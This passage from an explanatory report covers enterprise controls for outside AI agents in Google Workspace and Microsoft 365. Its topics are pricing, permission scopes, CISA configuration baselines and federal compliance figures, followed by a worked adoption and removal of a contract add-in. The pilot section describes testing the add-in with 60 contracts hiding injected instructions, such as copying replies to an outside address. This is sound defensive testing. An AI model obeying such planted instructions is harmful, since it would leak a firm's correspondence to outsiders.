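In Google's example, summarising a Drive file takes two calls, one to find it and one to read it. The free allowance therefore covers 2,500 summaries a day, or five per employee in a company where 500 employees share one internal agent.

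Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests. If the 500 employees each made 100 calls a day, the company would pay $5 to $25 a day, which is small compared with the cost of most AI services. A supplier whose million users each made 20 calls a day would pay $2,000 to $10,000 a day. The paid tier's free allowance would cover 20 million ordinary file downloads a day through the REST API. Failed tool calls can also count towards the bill, so an agent that often gets a tool's inputs wrong will cost more.

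MCP calls may cost Google more because its servers prepare summaries as well as fetching data. In May, Google expected fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard tiers. But that is a share of developers, not of the people who use their products, and the suppliers of popular assistants are likely to be in that group.

Critics also object that Google competes with the companies it is regulating. Parekh calls the rule a "toll gate" and notes that Gemini is already inside Workspace. Google's Gemini agent and coworker agents will compete with outside agents that must use Google's tools, pay its prices and accept its ban on building a competing Workspace product. Anthropic's connector initially had email-sending functions that smaller developers could not get, which made the concern more concrete. Smith noted that Google had not said who qualified as a partner.

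Google has since documented the sending tools, which removes the clearest example, but the conflict of interest remains because Google still decides which functions outside agents get, and when. It could answer much of the criticism by publishing its criteria for partners and offering the missing functions before February. It could also make the first calls on the paid tier free, as it does for the Drive REST API. Parekh sees the rule as Google's starting position and expects some negotiation.

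Before February, a company that uses outside agents should ask each supplier whether its product will use the MCP servers, which functions the product will lose and whether prices will rise. An agent that files reports in shared folders, for example, may need a person to do the last step.

### How Microsoft controls outside agents

Microsoft's controls depend more on the agent's permissions and its identity, which Conditional Access checks. Microsoft Graph separates drafting from sending, which `gmail.compose` combines. An agent with `Mail.ReadWrite` can prepare a draft but needs `Mail.Send` to send it, so a company can allow only drafting without writing a rule for each tool.

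Permissions still can't distinguish a reply to the supplier from an email to a stranger. Microsoft's dynamic risk controls might catch some of these cases, but their risk score was still in preview in November.

Microsoft's upload setting and store rules for MCP servers help a company decide which outside tools Copilot may call, while Google's November rule governs how outside agents call Workspace.

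Microsoft and Google both have trouble with undeclared agents, whether an agent bypasses Entra with an API key or its developer leaves Google's checkbox unticked. Microsoft customers must pay for Agent 365 licences to apply Conditional Access to agents, while Google charges developers for heavy use of its servers, and the developers may pass the charge on.

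## Public security baselines and a rollout worked through

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes recommended settings for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, called secure configuration baselines. They come from its Secure Cloud Business Applications (SCuBA) project, which began in 2022. Any organisation may use them, but US federal civilian agencies must apply some of them under Binding Operational Directive 25-01, which CISA issued on 17 December 2024.

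### What the directive requires for Microsoft 365

Each rule in the baselines is worded as either a "SHALL" or a "SHOULD". Under the implementation guidance for CISA's *BOD 25-01*, only SHALL rules can be mandatory, and a separate page has the authoritative list of those that are. Agencies had to report their tenants by 21 February 2025, start running CISA's checking tool by 25 April and apply the mandatory settings by 20 June. Only Microsoft 365 had a final baseline when the directive came out. A baseline that CISA does not update for a year drops out of the directive automatically.

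As of September 2025, CISA's *BOD 25-01* page listed 51 required configurations, mostly about sign-in, administrators and email. The table shows the ones that matter most for AI add-ins, along with recommended configurations from the baselines. "AAD" stands for Azure Active Directory, the former name of Entra.

| Rule | What it asks for | Mandatory for federal agencies? |
|---|---|---|
| `MS.AAD.5.1v1` | Let only administrators register apps | Yes |
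| `MS.AAD.5.2v1` | Restrict users' consent to apps | Yes |
| `MS.AAD.5.3v1` | Set up an admin consent workflow | Yes |
| `MS.POWERPLATFORM.2.1v1` | Restrict connectors in the default environment of Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building apps and workflows | Yes |
| `MS.DEFENDER.4.1v2` | Use DLP to block at least card numbers, US social security numbers and US taxpayer numbers | Yes |
| `MS.DEFENDER.6.1v1` | Turn on unified audit logging | Yes |
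| `MS.TEAMS.5.1v2` to `5.3v2` | Allow only approved Microsoft, third-party and custom apps in Teams | No |
| `MS.AAD.5.5v1` to `5.7v1` | Block passwords for apps, or limit how long passwords and certificates last | No |

The wording of `MS.AAD.5.2v1` has changed under the same number. In the September 2025 list, it read "Only administrators SHALL be allowed to consent to applications". By June 2026, CISA's Entra baseline read "User consent to applications SHALL be restricted". The newer version allows an organisation either to refuse all user consent or to let users approve apps from verified publishers for permissions it has classed as low-risk. The second option is more practical for a small IT department, because apps that request only a name and an email address don't need an administrator's approval. Anyone who cites the rule in a contract or an audit should specify which version they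 mean.

These consent rules would stop an employee from granting an unknown AI service access to all their email, as the Vercel employee apparently did. But an agency could meet all 51 rules and still let its staff install Claude for Word from the Office Store.

### The Google Workspace rules

CISA's *Google Common Controls*, in a 2025 version numbered 0.5, is stricter about connected apps:

| Rule | What it asks for |
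|---|---|
| `GWS.COMMONCONTROLS.10.1v0.5` | Restrict every Workspace service to trusted apps |
| `GWS.COMMONCONTROLS.10.2v0.5` | Do not let users approve even low-risk scopes |
| `GWS.COMMONCONTROLS.10.3v0.5` | Do not automatically trust the organisation's own apps |
| `GWS.COMMONCONTROLS.10.4v0.5` | Block third-party apps that no administrator has configured |
| `GWS.COMMONCONTROLS.11.1v0.5` | Allow only approved Marketplace apps |
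| `GWS.COMMONCONTROLS.14.1v0.5` | Send OAuth token logs and other critical logs to a central monitoring system |

All six use "SHALL", but none was on the directive's list in September 2025. *Free CISA tools for checking Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace settings* (2026) reported in November that the directive's page did not mention Google Workspace.

Rule 10.4 would have blocked Context.ai's app at Vercel, but it requires an administrator to approve each app by hand. CISA's instructions for rule 10.1 tell administrators to let only "trusted" apps use a service. Someone following them literally might mark every approved app as Trusted, although the narrower "Specific Google data" setting is better for most AI tools.

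### Rules for AI features

CISA has only recently begun to write rules for AI assistants and agents, and the September 2025 list of mandatory settings contained none. NIST's *Google Workspace Gemini 1.0.1 Checklist Revisions* (2026) records a CISA baseline for Gemini dated 27 July 2026.

CISA then released new versions of its two checking tools on 22 October, ScubaGear 2.0.0 for Microsoft 365 and ScubaGoggles 1.1.0 for Google Workspace. According to *檢查 Microsoft 365 與 Google Workspace 設定的 CISA 免費工具* (2026), the new ScubaGear includes a policy for blocking high-risk AI agents in Entra, and ScubaGoggles moved its Gemini baseline from alpha to beta. So companies should expect the Gemini rules to keep changing.

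Both tools are free. According to CISA's *ScubaGear* documentation, the tool reads a tenant's settings, compares them with the baseline and produces a report. A company can use a configuration file to record the risks it accepts, so that a deliberate exception does not look like an oversight in the next report. ScubaGear needs only a read-only administrator role for most products, but ScubaGoggles requires a super administrator, so the computer running it needs careful protection.

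A pass shows only that a setting has the expected value. CISA warns that ScubaGear ignores most of the conditions in a Conditional Access policy, so a policy with an overly broad exemption could pass. Checking the tenant's settings also doesn't show what an add-in's supplier does with a contract after receiving it.

*Google Gemini*, guidance from the UK's environment department (Defra), focuses on the choice of account. It distinguishes the enterprise version from the free one, which by default saves chats for 18 months and may use them to improve Google's AI. This is a good reason to keep employees from using personal accounts for work.

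US government customers also have to check individual features. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists agent and grounding features that are not authorised under FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US programme for approving cloud services. Google's compliance packages do not block these features, so customers may have to turn them off. A company that buys a certified AI product should likewise ask which features the certificate covers.

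### How many organisations apply the settings

The best evidence comes from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, whose office is publicly funded and has no security products to sell. The inspector general found that over 75% of federal civilian agencies had missed the deadline, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026). Bureaucracy Times' *The Directive Was Binding. The Compliance Was Optional* (2026) reports that 86% of 102 agencies missed the June 2025 deadline and 76% still did not comply eight months later. The inspector general noted that CISA has no power to compel agencies to comply.

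These figures cover the directive as a whole, so an agency might have restricted app consent, which takes a few clicks, and still have failed because it had not given every employee a phishing-resistant way to sign in. The figures also don't directly measure private companies. But if most agencies missed the deadline despite having a legal duty, free tools and written instructions, a company should not assume its own settings are right without checking.

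### A 500-person firm adopts a contract add-in

Suppose an engineering firm with 500 employees uses Microsoft 365. Its 12-person contracts team wants a small supplier's AI add-in, which reads contracts in Word and drafts emails in Outlook. The supplier also offers a nightly job that looks for contracts due for renewal.

**Request.** The team's manager applies for the add-in and becomes its owner, with a named deputy. IT asks which contracts the team will use, which companies will process the text, and what the product does when nobody is signed in. From the last answer, IT learns about the nightly job, which the firm leaves out for now because it would need access that the panels do not.

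**Approval.** The firm approves the add-in for the contracts team only. The supplier has completed Publisher Attestation but not Microsoft 365 Certification, so the firm asks for a recent penetration test report. It keeps the Office Store closed and uses the Exchange roles to block other Outlook add-ins. It also uploads the manifest itself, so that the add-in can't get new permissions unless the firm uploads a new manifest.

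Deployment could conflict with another CISA rule, `MS.AAD.7.4v1`, which forbids permanently active assignments for highly privileged roles, except for emergency accounts and some service accounts. Anthropic's workaround for the Integrated apps page uses an account with a permanently active role. Instead of using that workaround, the firm tries an active assignment that expires the same evening and checks whether the page accepts it.

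**Scopes.** The supplier's standard setup asks for `Files.Read.All`, `Mail.ReadWrite` and `Mail.Send`. The firm refuses all three and asks for a version that relies on the add-in's manifest permissions:

| Task | Permission granted | What the employee still does |
|---|---|---|
| Read a contract | `ReadDocument` in Word | Opens the contract |
| Draft a reply | `ReadWriteItem` in Outlook | Opens the email, checks the draft and sends it |

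`ReadWriteItem` lets the add-in change recipients, so the team has to check the address line as well as the text. If the supplier could not offer this version, the firm would look for another product.

**Content rules.** The firm's DLP rule for Copilot does not cover this add-in, so contracts about acquisitions and redundancies get a label that encrypts them and withholds the `EXTRACT` right. IT uses a dummy file to confirm that the add-in cannot read files with this label. The ordinary DLP rule for outgoing email still applies because employees send the drafts from Outlook.

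The firm turns on unified audit logging and collects Entra's sign-in logs and the Microsoft Graph activity logs that CISA lists under `MS.AAD.4.1v1`. Sending them to an outside monitoring system may require an Azure subscription. These logs do not cover what the Word panel sends to the supplier, so the firm requires the supplier to provide an export of prompts, answers and tool calls as a condition of the purchase, and limits who can read that export.

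In a six-week pilot, the team uses the add-in on expired contracts whose terms it already knows. IT also prepares 60 test contracts with hidden instructions, such as one to copy the reply to an outside address. If the add-in follows any of these instructions, the pilot stops until the supplier fixes the problem.

If all 60 test attacks failed, the firm could be fairly confident that similar attacks succeed less than 5% of the time, but this would not prove that the add-in is safe. If each attack had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the probability that all 60 would fail is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A determined attacker would also write attacks that differ from those tested.

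**Review.** Every three months the owner checks who still uses the add-in, whether the supplier has changed the model or its subprocessors, and whether the supplier still owns the add-in's web address. IT runs ScubaGear and uses the comparison feature in version 2.0.0 to find settings that have changed since the last run. If the model has changed, the 60 tests are repeated.

At the second review, the firm approves the nightly renewal job and grants it the `Sites.Selected` application permission for one SharePoint site that contains only signed contracts.

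### Removing the add-in

A year later the firm chooses another product. Removing the old add-in from the Integrated apps page takes away its panels, but the nightly job never used them, so the supplier's server can still request tokens and read the SharePoint site. The supplier also still has the text it already received.

The firm goes through the removal in this order:

1. **Stop scheduled work.** The owner signs in to the supplier's console, turns off the nightly job and disconnects any connectors. Doing this after cutting off sign-in might be impossible.
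2. **Export records.** The firm saves the transcripts it has a duty to keep, because the supplier will delete its copies later.
3. **Cut off access.** An administrator finds the app under Enterprise apps in Entra, disables sign-in and removes the permissions it holds, including its access to the SharePoint site. The administrator also cancels any API keys the firm created for it. An access token that Entra has already issued may work until it expires.
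4. **Uninstall the panels.** The administrator removes the add-in from Word and Outlook for the whole team.
5. **Have the supplier delete the text.** The request covers uploaded contracts, chats, search indexes, logs and copies held by subprocessors. It also asks when the backups will expire.

The firm leaves the disabled app in Entra instead of deleting it, since a deleted app may return the next time someone consents to it. If the supplier reported a breach, step 3 would come first, because an intruder might already have copied the app's tokens, as probably happened at Context.ai.

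After the firm cuts off access, the supplier can still run jobs that need no new data. If the supplier had built an index of renewal dates, its server could keep emailing reminders. A reminder that arrives after the removal would show that a job is still running and that the supplier still has some of the firm's data. The firm cannot inspect the supplier's servers, so it needs a deletion deadline in the contract and written confirmation of the deletion.

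According to Google, tightening the Marketplace setting in Google Workspace may cut employees off from apps they installed earlier, but they can still use apps an administrator installed for them. Separate settings for Drive apps, Chat apps and Calendar add-ons override the Marketplace setting. An administrator removing an AI tool should therefore uninstall it, check those settings and block it under API controls.

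A month later, IT searches Entra's sign-in logs for the old app's ID, including sign-ins the app made without a user. A Google administrator would search the OAuth token log. Any successful request after the removal date means the app still has access somewhere.
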